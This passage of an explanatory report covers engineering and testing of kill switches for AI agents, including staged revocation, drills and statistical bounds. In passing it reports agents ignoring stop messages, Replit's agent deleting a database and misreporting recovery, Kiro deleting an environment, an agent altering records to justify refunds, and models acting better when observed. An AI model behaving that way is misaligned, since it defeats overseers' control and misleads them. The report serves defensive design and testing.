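Agents built on the same model may also fail together. If the shop runs 100 of them and the average compliance rate is 90%, ten might ignore every stop message or, far more dangerously, all 100 might ignore the same one message in ten.

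A stop message can still be worth sending, because an agent that obeys it stops causing effects while revocation is still spreading. Suppose the shop sends one when it orders the stop, and the agent obeys within ten seconds. At most three refunds then go through, one already in flight and two issued in those ten seconds. If the agent ignores the message, up to 121 go through before the payment company refuses its key.

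| Chance that the agent obeys | Average of these two limits | Most refunds that can go through |
|---|---|---|
| No message sent | 121 | 121 |
| 23%, as in Munirathinam's mock task | 94 | 121 |
| 90% | 15 | 121 |

The critics are right about the last column, since no compliance rate below 100% changes the maximum. But a message that takes almost no effort to send could prevent about a hundred refunds on an average bad morning. The shop can make the agent more likely to comply by signing the message and placing it in the conversation. The message should also say clearly that the task is cancelled, because a budget warning may make the agent hurry. Staff should continue the revocation even if the agent replies that it has stopped.

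## Removing authority in stages without causing new damage

After sending the stop message, staff remove the agent's authority. Removing it all at once may cause new damage by interrupting work that was going well. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on the security of software identities, warns that a shutdown can cause a second incident when other work depends on the agent. Its analysis draws on a blog post by Cerbos, which sells authorisation software.

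### What a stop can break

Suppose an agent is moving a customer's 50-euro credit from an old account to a new one. It deducts the credit from the old account, then adds it to the new one. If the agent is stopped between these steps, the customer has no credit in either account. A database can prevent this by treating both steps as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction usually can't cover two companies' systems.

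An agent may also lock a record so that nobody else changes it while the agent works. Databases release many of their own locks when a connection closes, but a lock that a program wrote into a table as ordinary data remains. Liquibase, a common tool for changing the structure of databases, uses such a lock, and if someone kills a run partway, later runs may wait until a person clears the lock.

Other systems may need the agent's answers. If the shop's warehouse waits for the agent to approve each return, parcels pile up after the agent is stopped. *Kill Switch (AI)*, a glossary entry from the vendor PointGuard AI, lists alerts to dependent systems as a common feature of kill switches. An alert would let the warehouse send returns to a person for approval instead.

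Ending the process also destroys evidence in its memory, which may include the only list of programs the agent has started or a request that no log recorded. Staff can preserve it by freezing the process, which halts it but keeps its memory, and copying the memory before they end it. A frozen process still holds its locks, so they shouldn't leave it frozen for long. Allwork.Space reports that a proposed US law on AI shutdowns would require developers to preserve forensic records.

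### A ladder of reductions

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the usual manual button as a hard stop that cuts network connections, shuts down the agent's software and revokes its keys all at once. The shop can instead remove the agent's authority in five steps.

| Step | What it prevents | What continues | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new sub-agents or credentials | New holders of authority | Everything the agent and its helpers already do | Jobs that need more helpers or a fresh credential |
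| No irreversible actions | Refunds, e-mails, permanent deletions | Look-ups, drafts, changes that staff can restore | Work that needs a payment or message to finish |
| Read-only access | All changes to records | Look-ups and summaries for staff | Half-written changes and locks the agent can no longer release |
| No network | Leaks, and all use of outside services, including the model | Programs already running on the machine | Other systems that connect to the agent |
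| Process ended | Anything the process itself could do | Orphans and jobs stored elsewhere | Evidence in memory that nobody has copied |

The shop removes the power to create authority first because helpers could otherwise multiply faster than the shop revokes them. But that step alone doesn't stop wrong refunds. If the supervisor waits five minutes before taking the next step, the agent issues 60 more refunds, worth 2,400 euros in total. The shop should block irreversible actions together with the first step.

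To do that, the shop needs to have decided beforehand which actions are irreversible. Whether an action is reversible can change with time. Staff can easily correct a wrong delivery address at ten o'clock, but not after the warehouse has sent the parcel at eleven. The shop could treat address changes as irreversible, or hold every parcel whose address the agent has changed.

Read-only access can also cause harm. An agent that can open web pages can put customers' names in the address of a page it requests, which sends them to whoever runs the website. Blocking the network prevents this.

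On the shop's bad morning, the supervisor could use the ladder like this. At 10:00 she removes the agent's right to start helpers and sets the effect gate to refuse refunds and e-mails. The helper on the other firm's server can bypass the gate, so she also has its separate key revoked. The agent goes on sorting complaints and drafting replies, which staff check before sending. At 10:20 staff find that the agent is also changing order records to make its refunds look justified. The supervisor makes its access read-only, and staff then freeze the process, copy its memory and end the process. If the agent had tried to send the customer list to a stranger, she should have blocked the network immediately.

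### Halfway through a database migration

The best place to stop can depend on how far a job has got. Suppose another agent at the shop is moving customers' addresses from an old database table to a new one. It copies the addresses, switches the shop's four web servers to the new table one at a time, and then deletes the old table.

| When the stop comes | State of the addresses | What should happen next |
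|---|---|---|
| During copying | The old table is complete and in use | End the process. Staff can finish or delete the copy later |
| After two servers have switched | New changes go to two different tables | Put all four servers on the same table, then end the process |
| Before the deletion | The new table is in use and the old one is a backup | End the process |
| After the deletion | Only the new table exists | End the process, and use another backup if the copy contains errors |

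Interrupting the agent is dangerous in the middle of the switch. If customers change four addresses a minute and half of the changes reach each table, a half-hour interruption leaves about 60 new addresses only in the old table and 60 only in the new one. Restricting the agent to read-only access would cause this damage, because it could not switch the remaining servers.

Blocking irreversible actions works better here. The agent can still finish the switch but can't delete the old table. This resembles a category 1 emergency stop, which brings a machine to rest before removing its power. The shop should set a time limit of perhaps two minutes, after which another program completes or reverses the switch. If staff suspect that the agent is corrupting addresses, they should stop it immediately.

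The shop can avoid the problem by having every server write to both tables during the switch. Each table then has all the new addresses, so staff can interrupt the migration at any point without splitting the data. This takes more work to plan, but a hard stop then does much less damage.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose a change that was similarly risky to interrupt. According to Permission Protocol's *What AWS Kiro's 13-Hour Outage Teaches Us About AI Agent Governance* (2026), a vendor's post based on a Financial Times report, the agent decided to delete and recreate an entire environment, which led to a 13-hour outage of a service in mainland China. Refusing the deletion would have prevented the outage, but stopping the agent between deletion and recreation would have left the service with no environment until someone else rebuilt it.

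### Repairing interrupted work

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to clean up long jobs that fail partway. They divided a job into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga, and gave each transaction a compensating action. If the job can't continue, the system runs the compensating actions for the finished transactions in reverse order.

The shop could treat the exchange of a broken lamp as a saga.

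| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve a new lamp in the warehouse | Release the lamp |
| Refund a price difference of 10 euros | Ask the customer to return the 10 euros |
| Book a courier | Cancel the courier |
| E-mail the customer | Send a correction |

If the stop comes after the agent has booked the courier, the shop cancels the courier, asks for the 10 euros and then releases the lamp. If the shop released the lamp first, another customer could buy it while the courier was still on the way.

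Refunds and e-mails are hard to reverse, so it makes sense to do them last. Sometimes it is better to finish the job than to cancel it. If the exchange is correct and only the e-mail is missing, sending it is less disruptive than cancelling everything else.

Compensating actions need authority after the stop. If the shop's clean-up program uses the agent's login at the courier company, revoking that login also disables the clean-up. But if the shop lets the agent keep the login, an agent that has just issued 40 wrong refunds decides which ones to correct. In a 2025 case that NHI Mgmt Group lists, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, fabricated data and misreported the recovery.

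A separate recovery process solves both problems. It can be an ordinary program, without a language model, whose credentials let it cancel couriers and release lamps but not issue refunds. The credentials stay disabled until the supervisor orders a stop, so the agent can't use them before then. The program reads the list of finished steps from a record the agent can't change, such as the effect gate's log. It also has its own identity, so its cancellations are distinguishable from the agent's residual effects in the courier company's records.

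The recovery process can also make mistakes, so it needs the same protection against duplicates as the agent, and staff need a way to stop it. Staff also have to decide difficult cases, such as whether to ask a customer for money back.

### The dispute over graded control

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud company AWS, argued in November 2026 that safety should come mainly from how companies build their systems. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* reports that he compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort. He wants an agent to have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. Moore (2026), in *'Get the foundation right'*, reports that he also urges companies to be bold in deploying AI. AWS has a commercial interest in this because it sells the computing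 power agents run on.

Garman's upper limit would not have prevented the Kiro outage. According to Permission Protocol, two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but a permissions error gave it the access of a single operator, which was enough to delete the environment. His call for narrower permissions is therefore the more useful half of his rule. An opinion piece in TechInformed goes further, arguing that a company relying on a kill switch has already made a mistake, because a properly governed agent never gets a task outside policy. But the shop's agent has to issue refunds as part of its job. A cap can limit how much it pays out, but the agent could still act within its permissions and refund a customer who falsely claimed that a lamp arrived broken.

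The security company Check Point wants to keep the kill switch but use it rarely, according to ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, Check Point says software should stop it immediately, because people can't react fast enough. More often, the company says, a misbehaving agent is trying too hard to finish its task and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files that are in its way. Check Point would steer such an agent with a control that checks each planned action against the original task, blocks dangerous ones and offers a safe alternative. For example, if the shop's agent tried to refund an order without evidence, the control could refuse and suggest asking the customer for a photograph.

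In Check Point's own research, steering agents to a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as with no security control. ETN gives no figures and notes that this was a laboratory experiment, not a test of a commercial product. The experiment compared steering with blocking individual actions, so it doesn't show whether steering is as safe as a shutdown. As ETN reports it, the safety result also concerns attacks, while Check Point recommends steering mainly for agents that nobody has attacked.

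The main objection to graded control is that it gives a misbehaving agent time. An agent that loses one tool can look for another, and a hijacked agent may use the delay to copy data. Straiker, which sells a kill switch, argues that blocking one action may not be enough and that security teams must be able to contain the agent itself. Its product can also revoke single tools, so Straiker evidently sees a use for partial measures.

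Steering has another weakness if a language model judges each action. Such checks can catch some mistakes, but they can't support a guarantee, for the same reason that a model's compliance rate can't. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, by the developer of another kind of control, overstates this weakness when it calls the checks "structurally useless" against the ways autonomous systems actually fail.

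Check Point's distinction between overeager and hijacked agents also gives poor guidance during an incident. ETN presents the attack on Hugging Face as an example of overeager agents, yet those agents behaved much as hijacked ones might have. Staff who judged the agents overeager and chose to steer them rather than stop them might have left them running. It is safer to base the response on what an agent can do next than on its presumed motive.

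OpenAI plans to use both approaches. Goryachev (2026) quotes the company as saying that it is building tiered responses to misbehaviour and eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

### How far to go down the ladder

The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the agent is at fault, h the harm it could still do after a given reduction, and c the cost of the interruption. The expected cost of that reduction is

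p × h + c

Suppose the shop's staff need 30 minutes to investigate. In that time, a faulty agent left running would issue 360 wrong refunds worth 14,400 euros. The other figures below are rough guesses for illustration.

| What the shop does | Harm if the agent is at fault (h) | Cost of interruption (c) | Expected cost if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the agent running | €14,400 | €0 | €7,200 |
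| Blocks irreversible actions | €200 | €100 | €200 |
| Ends the process | €0 | €400 | €400 |

Ending the process costs 300 euros more in interruption than blocking irreversible actions. It is worth doing only if p × h, the expected harm the block would still allow, exceeds 300 euros. Here h is 200 euros, so the block is better even if the agent is certainly at fault.

That changes if the agent might still leak the customer list. If a leak would cost 50,000 euros, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of 500 euros, so the shop should end the process or at least cut off its network access. An unlikely harm can justify a full stop if it is large enough and nobody can reverse it.

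| | Interruption is cheap | Interruption is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can reverse the next action | Steer or stop, whichever is simpler | Steer the agent or narrow its permissions |
| Staff cannot reverse the next action | Stop at once | Refuse that action and let a recovery process bring the work to a safe point |

When an agent has been hijacked, its "next action" has to mean the worst one it can still take, because the attacker chooses it. The same applies when staff don't understand the fault. The critics of graded control are therefore right when the operator can't list the dangerous actions or can't reliably block them. If an effect gate covers every refund and e-mail, the agent gains little from extra time, because it can't issue refunds or send e-mails however long it runs.

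The harm from an interruption can also change from minute to minute. In the migration, an interruption does almost no harm during copying but a lot when two of the four servers have switched. Frequent stops also do harm that builds up over months. Check Point warns that if security controls interrupt work too readily, users will look for ways around them, and the shop may then have no reliable way to stop an agent.

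### Shutdowns that affect other people

Stopping more than one agent also interrupts people who had no part in the fault. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. Disconnecting a data centre affects far more than disconnecting one chip, and blocking many network addresses affects far more than blocking one.

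Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt the incident. An operator can block a criminal who is using a commercial model by cutting off that person's access, but such a narrow measure may not stop an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Stopping that agent may require several broader shutdowns, coordinated between different owners, and Feldgoise and colleagues accept that the extra disruption may then be justified.

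In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after an order from the US government. This broad shutdown cut off users in the United Kingdom without warning, according to NEPIC. In *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, Ofonagoro suggests that businesses keep a redundant system that can immediately switch to another model. That would keep the shop's customer service running if its model provider shut down. But if the shop stops the agent itself, the same backup could restart the faulty agent on a different model, so the shop has to disable automatic switching for that agent before stopping it.

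## Testing a kill switch by drill and measurement

The shop has so far assumed that the payment company needs ten minutes to refuse the agent and that no more than three e-mails are in flight at once. If either figure is too low, so is the shop's bound on residual effects. The shop can test these assumptions by ordering a stop under controlled conditions and counting what still gets through.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls such a test a stand-down drill. The organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. The article names neither an author nor an original publisher, so the origin of the term is unclear. It advises giving agents no access until the organisation is sure they will obey a stop order. The drill measures whether an agent can still act,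 which is more useful than measuring obedience, because an agent that has lost all its access passes whether or not it would have obeyed. The article says the drill must involve agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a more detailed drill for broadband companies. An employee asks a test agent for several harmless simulated changes, including a message to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws permission halfway through. A green light on a dashboard does not count as evidence, so someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

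### Running the drill

Neither proposal says how many times to repeat the drill or how to measure its result. A team could fill in the rest like this:

1. List every channel through which the agent can cause an effect.
2. Replace the real target of each channel with a recording stand-in, a program that accepts and logs the agent's requests but does nothing else.
3. Give the agent a realistic workload with sub-agents, queued messages and scheduled jobs.
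4. Order the stop at a random moment, through the same button, accounts and staff as in an emergency.
5. Keep the stand-ins running until the longest-lived credential has expired and every scheduled job has had its turn.
6. Count the effects that the stand-ins recorded after the order.
7. For each channel, report the residual effects and the slowest revocation.

The list of channels is easy to get wrong because even one product can need several stops. ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, has separate controls for ending an agent's current execution plan, switching off the trigger that starts it, and setting its status so that no new execution begins. A drill that used only the first control could miss the trigger starting the agent again a minute later.

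For the shop, the list might look like this.

| Channel | Stand-in | How long to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | A payment service that moves no money | Until the longest token expires |
| E-mail | A mail server that delivers nothing | Until its queue is empty |
| Nightly payments | A copy of the nightly job, connected to the payment stand-in | Until the job has run at 2:00 |
| Saved instructions | A new agent session with the same memory | Until the session has read its memory and worked for several rounds |
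| Anything else | A program that records attempts to reach any other address | As long as the longest of the above |

The last row covers channels that nobody thought of. OpenAI's package server was one, and a record of unexpected connections through it could have revealed the gap before any agent reached Hugging Face.

Drills should stop the agent at random times because the delay before it loses authority depends on where it is in its cycle. If every drill stops the agent five minutes after it receives a one-hour token, the token always has 55 minutes left. Always stopping it just before a renewal makes revocation look nearly instant, because the token is about to expire anyway.

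#### Measuring the real services

The shop has to measure how long the real payment company keeps accepting the agent's key after revocation, because a test against a stand-in doesn't measure this. The shop can use a test system that the company provides or make real one-cent refunds to its own account. The test system may revoke keys faster than the live one, so the shop should ask the company whether both systems use the same caches.

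The shop can measure this with a probe, a small program that uses the agent's key to send a harmless request every half second after the revocation. The probe should keep going after the first refusal because a large service runs on many servers, and one may refuse the key after 40 seconds while another accepts it for 130. The revocation delay runs until the last acceptance, so a probe that stopped at the first refusal would measure less than a third of it.

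SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies how long they would need to replace every credential, and when they last actually did it rather than working through it on paper. A written estimate usually covers only the steps in the plan, while a real attempt also shows which employee has the login for the payment company's console and whether that login still works.

#### Measuring the damage of the stop

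A drill should also show what stops working when the kill switch is used. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence, argues that programmes should demonstrate under stress that they can revoke authority across all delegated processes, that independent records confirm the revocation, and that operators can continue essential work without the AI.

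The shop could test the last of these by having staff handle complaints without the agent for an hour. It should also count half-finished orders, unreleased locks, and unrelated agents that stopped by mistake, because a switch can stop every effect in a second and still leave 60 customers with two addresses.

### Counting in the receivers' records

Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) argues that no agent should control the only authoritative record of what it did. It draws this lesson from Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson concealed losses of about £827 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades.

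A record can be wrong without any deception. A drill that relied on the log from Joshi's harness would have passed the Ctrl-C stop, even though it left his command running. The payment stand-in records each refund request when it arrives, regardless of what the harness logs.

The receiving system's record can also show how far each effect got. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that after a stop, staff may have to find out whether a payment is pending, complete or still possible to cancel. A drill gives them practice in doing so.

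### Errors that make a stop look better than it was

#### Clocks and simultaneous events

Suppose the mail stand-in's clock is half a second slow. At five e-mails a second, two or three e-mails that commit just after the stop order will be timestamped before it, so the drill will leave them out.

The drill program can avoid comparing clocks by writing a marker into each stand-in's record and giving the stop order as soon as every stand-in has confirmed the marker. Everything recorded after the marker counts as residual. This may slightly overstate the residual, because the count can include a few effects from just before the order.

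If two events have the same millisecond timestamp, even a perfect clock can't show which came first. Joshi warns that a test that treats such ties as "after" will sometimes fail when nothing is wrong, so he uses sequence numbers instead. If the marker is entry 4,017 and a refund is entry 4,018, the refund came later, whatever their timestamps.

#### Late logs

Real providers may show customers their logs with a delay. If staff check the payment company's log one minute after the drill and the log is five minutes behind, they will find no residual refunds, even if some occurred. Staff can end the drill with a recognisable refund and wait for it to appear. If the company adds entries in order, the log has caught up once that refund appears. Otherwise, staff have to wait out the longest delay the company states.

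#### Averages

In a made-up series of 299 stops, the payment company refuses the agent after two seconds in 290 cases and after 600 seconds in the other nine. The average delay is 20 seconds, which at the shop's rate suggests about four refunds get through per stop. But in each of the nine slow stops, 120 refunds get through. The median delay, two seconds, is even more misleading. The shop should report the slowest stop, and preferably the whole list.

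#### Stopping the clock too soon

An agent that shows no activity may not have stopped. In one of Joshi's tests of failing services, the harness waited 17 to 18 seconds after the third overload error before it tried again. Anyone who ordered a stop early in that wait and watched for ten seconds would have seen no activity, whether or not the stop had worked. In 15 of 88 runs in another set of tests, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they kept running.

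Drills take much longer when authority is long-lived. Microsoft's tokens can last up to 28 hours, so a shop that relied on one would have to watch for 28 hours after each stop, and 300 drills in a row would take 350 days. The shop can finish sooner by labelling every effect with its drill number, so that the next drill can start while the stand-ins still listen for late effects from earlier ones.

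Joshi's tests use a simulated clock, so minutes of retries pass in milliseconds. But he found that it had hidden a real wait in his installed program, so some drills have to run in real time.

If a channel still accepts the agent when the observation ends, the record should state the delay as "more than 28 hours". Leaving the run out would remove the slowest result from the series. If a run's logs are missing, the shop should record the run as inconclusive rather than as a pass, because the fault that destroyed the logs may also have broken the stop.

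### Planting an orphan

If a drill finds no leftover work, either the stop worked or the checker missed what was left. The shop can test the checker by planting an orphan. A tester starts a small program from the agent's account, detaches it from the agent and keeps it out of the records that the shutdown uses. The program requests a labelled one-cent refund from the payment stand-in every minute. The checker has to report the program. If it reports that the shutdown is complete instead, its earlier clean results don't show that the stop worked.

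The orphan must be able to reach only the stand-in, and it should stop automatically after a day in case the testers also lose track of it. The employee who reads the checker's report shouldn't know which drills include an orphan. Some orphans should stay inactive for several hours, because a checker that only counts refunds will miss them during that time. The shop should also plant different kinds of orphans, such as a scheduled job and a saved instruction.

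#### Who does the checking

In Lu's design for test environments, an independent verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks after a coordinated shutdown and confirms that the agent's permissions have been revoked. It can also test other controls, such as a network block that everyone relies on.

Neither the agent nor the shutdown software may change the verifier's criteria or records. Otherwise, faulty shutdown software could record a failed shutdown as successful. The verifier reports what it checked, the evidence and anything it could not resolve. It must check again whenever someone changes the relevant configuration.

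Lu observes that checking a specific condition can be much easier than doing the agent's task. The shop's verifier can check whether a refund program is still running without judging whether a customer deserves a refund, so it can be an ordinary program that customers' messages can't manipulate. To check credentials, the verifier should try using the key rather than rely on the issuer's confirmation, which can be wrong.

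A clean report covers only the conditions that the verifier checked. Lu also warns against making an emergency stop wait for the verifier. At the shop, the supervisor should stop the agent first and let the verifier check for leftovers afterwards. Staff can then use the findings to decide whether it is safe to restart the agent.

### Testing the harness with scripted replies

Full drills are slow, and a real model never behaves exactly the same way twice. Joshi's method finds many faults in a harness before any real model runs in it.

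He begins with an invariant, a statement that must hold in every run. For a stop, the central invariant is that after the harness has accepted the stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. Further ones require the harness to withdraw open approval requests and to stop the agent's helpers. He then replaces the model with a program that sends prepared replies. The program can hold back a reply for as long as the test needs, which freezes the harness at a chosen point. Joshi's plan calls for a stop at each of these points:

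- before the request to the model goes out
- while the reply is arriving
- while an approval request is open
- during a slow hook, an extra program that the harness runs at set moments
- while a tool is running
- while the harness waits to retry a failed request

Joshi repeats the open-approval and slow-hook tests 30 times each to catch faults that depend on which of two events happens first. Such faults can be hard to find. One of his stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he found no cause.

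These aimed stops complement the random ones in the drill. If an agent works for 30 seconds and can escape a stop only during one five-millisecond window, 300 random stops have just a 5% chance of hitting that window, while a test that freezes the harness there hits it every time.

Like Khan, Joshi deliberately breaks his own program to check that his tests detect the fault, a technique called mutation testing. Three planted changes altered the recorded behaviour in 35, 8 and 16 of about 40 test situations. The planted orphan checks the drill in the same way.

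Joshi's tests needed scripted failures for full coverage. The function that runs his agent can leave its loop at 62 points. The full set of tests reached all of them, but one large group of tests without the failure scripts reached only 16.

Joshi's own results show the method's limits. The invariant requires that no tool *starts* after a stop, so a command that was already running can finish without violating it, as happened with Ctrl-C. Another group of tests had been failing unnoticed because the automatic checks ran the harness in only one of its two modes. The method is sound, but Joshi has published neither the harness nor the tests, so nobody else can confirm his results yet.

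### Varying the conditions

A stop that works on a quiet day may fail during an outage, when the shop is more likely to need it. The drill should therefore include at least these conditions.

| Condition | How to create it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Send ten times the usual number of requests | Stop orders that wait behind ordinary messages |
| Network split | Cut the link between the control service and one stand-in after the agent has logged in | Services that keep accepting the agent because of an old copy of its permissions |
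| Unavailable control service | Switch off the effect gate or the lease renewal service | Actions that succeed when the system should fail closed |
| Missing operator | Have the person on call ignore the alert | Time until someone else with the right and the login gives the order |
| Several agents at once | Stop one member of a team, then the whole team | Agents that restart the stopped one, and unrelated agents that stop too |
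| Stop during start-up | Give the order while the agent's process is starting | Work that began before the process could receive a stop |
| Stop during a retry | Make a service fail, then give the order while the agent waits | Another attempt when the wait ends |

Joshi describes how the start-up case can happen. If someone kills a run after the harness has locked its records but before it is ready to receive stop signals, the command keeps running and the lock remains.

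An absent operator may cause the longest delay. SANS asks whether anyone would receive an alert within the hour if a slow attack began at two o'clock on a Saturday morning. A drill that staff know about in advance can't test this, because everyone will be at their desk. The shop can announce the month of the drill but not the date, and use stand-ins so that a slow response does no harm.

A stop that works under each condition alone may still fail when two occur together, such as a network split during a retry. Seven conditions make 21 pairs, so the shop will have to choose the pairs that seem most likely or most harmful.

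### How many drills are enough

Suppose every stop has the same probability p of breaking the guarantee, and the drills are independent of each other. The chance that n drills all pass is

(1 − p)^n

If the violation rate p is 1%, the chance that 300 drills all pass is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. After 300 clean drills, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n clean drills, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

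The same calculation applies to the slowest stop. Since 1% of stops take longer than the 99th percentile, the chance that none of 299 drills takes that long is 0.99^299, or 4.95%. After 299 drills, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that its slowest stop exceeds the 99th percentile, so it can use that time as a cautious estimate of the percentile. With 298 drills, the chance that none takes that long is slightly over 5%, so 299 is the minimum.

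| Drills, all without a violation | Violation rate is below, with 95% confidence | The slowest stop exceeds this percentile, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 36th |
| 10 | 26% | 74th |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90th |
| 59 | 5% | 95th |
| 300 | 1% | 99th |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 99.9th |

A switch that fails more often than it works can still pass three demonstrations in a row, and three may be all that a salesperson shows a customer. The machine-safety standard calls for only ten measurements, but machine builders take them at the worst point of the machine's motion, and a brake's performance varies much less than that of a network of other companies' servers.

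A 1% failure rate may also be too high. If the shop stops agents 20 times a year, it has an 18% chance of at least one failure that year. And one stop in a hundred may still take longer than the slowest of the 299, by any amount, so drills can't replace an enforced limit.

#### When a drill fails

The shop can decide in advance to allow one violation, but it then needs 473 drills for the same 1% bound. It can't run 300 drills, see a violation and then add 173 more, because that would give a faulty switch a second chance to pass.

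A violation usually calls for a repair, which resets the count of clean drills to zero because the earlier drills tested a different system. If the shop repairs the harness after 250 clean drills and one failure, it has no clean drills of the repaired version.

#### Several claims at once

A record that covers five channels contains five claims. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%. To keep the overall chance at or below 5%, the shop can require 99% confidence for each channel, which takes 459 clean drills to show a failure rate below 1%. One drill can test all five channels, so 459 drills in total are enough.

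The checker can miss violations, which adds uncertainty to the drill results. If it finds all 20 planted orphans, the shop can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 14% of orphans of those kinds. If the checker missed 14% of all violations, 300 clean drills would put the true violation rate below about 1.2% instead of 1%, with combined confidence of at least 90%.

### What the calculation leaves out

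The formula holds only if the drills are independent. Suppose the shop runs 30 drills on each of ten days, and a cache that changes overnight decides whether stops work. All the drills on one day then have the same outcome, so the 300 drills give no more information than ten independent drills, which would put the violation rate below 26%. Spreading the drills over more days, servers and software restarts is better than running them all in one afternoon.

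The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the series. If the shop divides 300 drills equally among seven conditions, each condition gets about 43, so the rate during a network split could be nearly 7% even though the overall rate is below 1%. If most of the shop's real emergencies involve a network split, the overall figure is far too optimistic. The drills provide no bound for a condition they never include. For example, 300 clean stops with a working control service provide no evidence about stops when that service is down.

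The calculation also fails if the agent adapts, because the formula assumes that failures are random and equally likely each time. An agent that looks for a way to continue, or an attacker who controls it, chooses the moment and the channel. Random drills almost never hit the five-millisecond window, but an attacker may be able to hit it at will. An agent may also notice that the payment service is a stand-in and behave better than usual, as compliance studies suggest some models might.

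Lu's answer to this is silent monitoring, which collects records through a one-way channel and keeps them where the agent can't read them. The monitor gives the agent no sign that its behaviour has attracted attention. Lu accepts that an agent may recognise the monitoring anyway, so the controls have to work even if it does.

The shop can also test against an opponent. Tsipursky recommends hiding an instruction in a document that the agent is asked to summarise, such as a demand to forward records, presented as a new security policy. For a stop drill, the hidden instruction could tell the agent to start a spare helper whenever it loses access to a tool. A skilled tester, or another agent, could also spend several days trying to cause any effect after the stop. If they fail, the shop knows how much effort the switch withstood, but it can't convert that into a percentage.

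### Few published results

Published results from full drills seem rare. Most of the available evidence comes from small experiments on single controls. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026), a blog post that includes much of its code, tests a hard stop, a spending limit, a pause for human approval and a control that breaks persistent loops. Khan's framework tests are more thorough but use small workflows with no real provider.

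Fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds, is at a similar stage. Joshi placed a relay between his harness and a real model provider. The relay could delay a reply, cut the connection or report an overload. In one session he ran nine scenarios three times each. When the relay reported an overload for every request, the harness gave up after about 260 seconds, although its screen showed a time about five minutes later. These runs tested retries rather than stops, but they show that a control screen can be wrong about what the program is doing.

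Real incidents also provide a few timings. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Eurasia Review, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The one-hour figure covers the time from detection to isolation in a single incident. It doesn't show how many effects occurred in that hour, which would be measured in a drill.

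Companies also have little reason to publish a failed drill, since attackers can learn from it where to look. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that no common international record exists of agent-control failures and near misses. It proposes standard reports covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Companies could report failed drills in the same form, and others could then repeat the drills on their own systems.

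### A sample test record

A drill's result is useful only together with its conditions, so the record should state both, along with what the drill did not test. The record also needs an expiry date, because a new model version, a new tool or a change to a provider's cache setting can make the result invalid. The figures in this example are invented and assume that the shop sends all refunds and e-mails through an effect gate that responds to a stop order within one second.

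| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a stop order, at most 1 refund and 8 e-mails commit, all within 10 seconds of the order |
| System | Refund agent with three helpers; fixed versions of the model, harness and gate |
| Main conditions | Ordinary load, all services reachable, stops at random moments on 30 different days |
| Main result | 300 drills, no violations, none inconclusive; violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
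| Most residual effects | 1 refund, 7 e-mails |
| Slowest revocation | Gate: 0.9 seconds. Payment company, by probe: 580 seconds, which applies to any use of the key outside the gate |
| Stress conditions | 30 drills under heavy load and 30 with a network split, no violations; rate below 10% in each |
| Check of the checker | Found all 20 planted orphans |
| Observation | Until every token had expired and the nightly job had run |
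| Not tested | Gate unavailable, operator missing, stop during start-up, agents that try to avoid a stop |
| Checked by | An employee outside the team that runs the agent, from the stand-ins' records |
| Expires | After 90 days, or at the first change to the model, harness, gate, tools, credentials or provider settings |

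## What laws and official guidance require developers to show

None of the AI laws discussed here would require the shop to produce a test record like the one above. The closest duty is in financial trading, where the European Union has required a working kill function since 2018.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 covers investment firms whose software decides when and how to place orders. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. An order reaches its commit point when it is executed, so the kill function does not have to reverse completed trades. The firm must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader or client.

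The regulation does not define "immediately" in seconds, but it requires the firm's monitoring to raise an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function at all times, or direct contact with someone who does.

Once a year, the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. Its risk managers record the results of the yearly assessment in a validation report, which senior management must approve. A firm could pass this stress test without knowing how many orders still execute after a stop.

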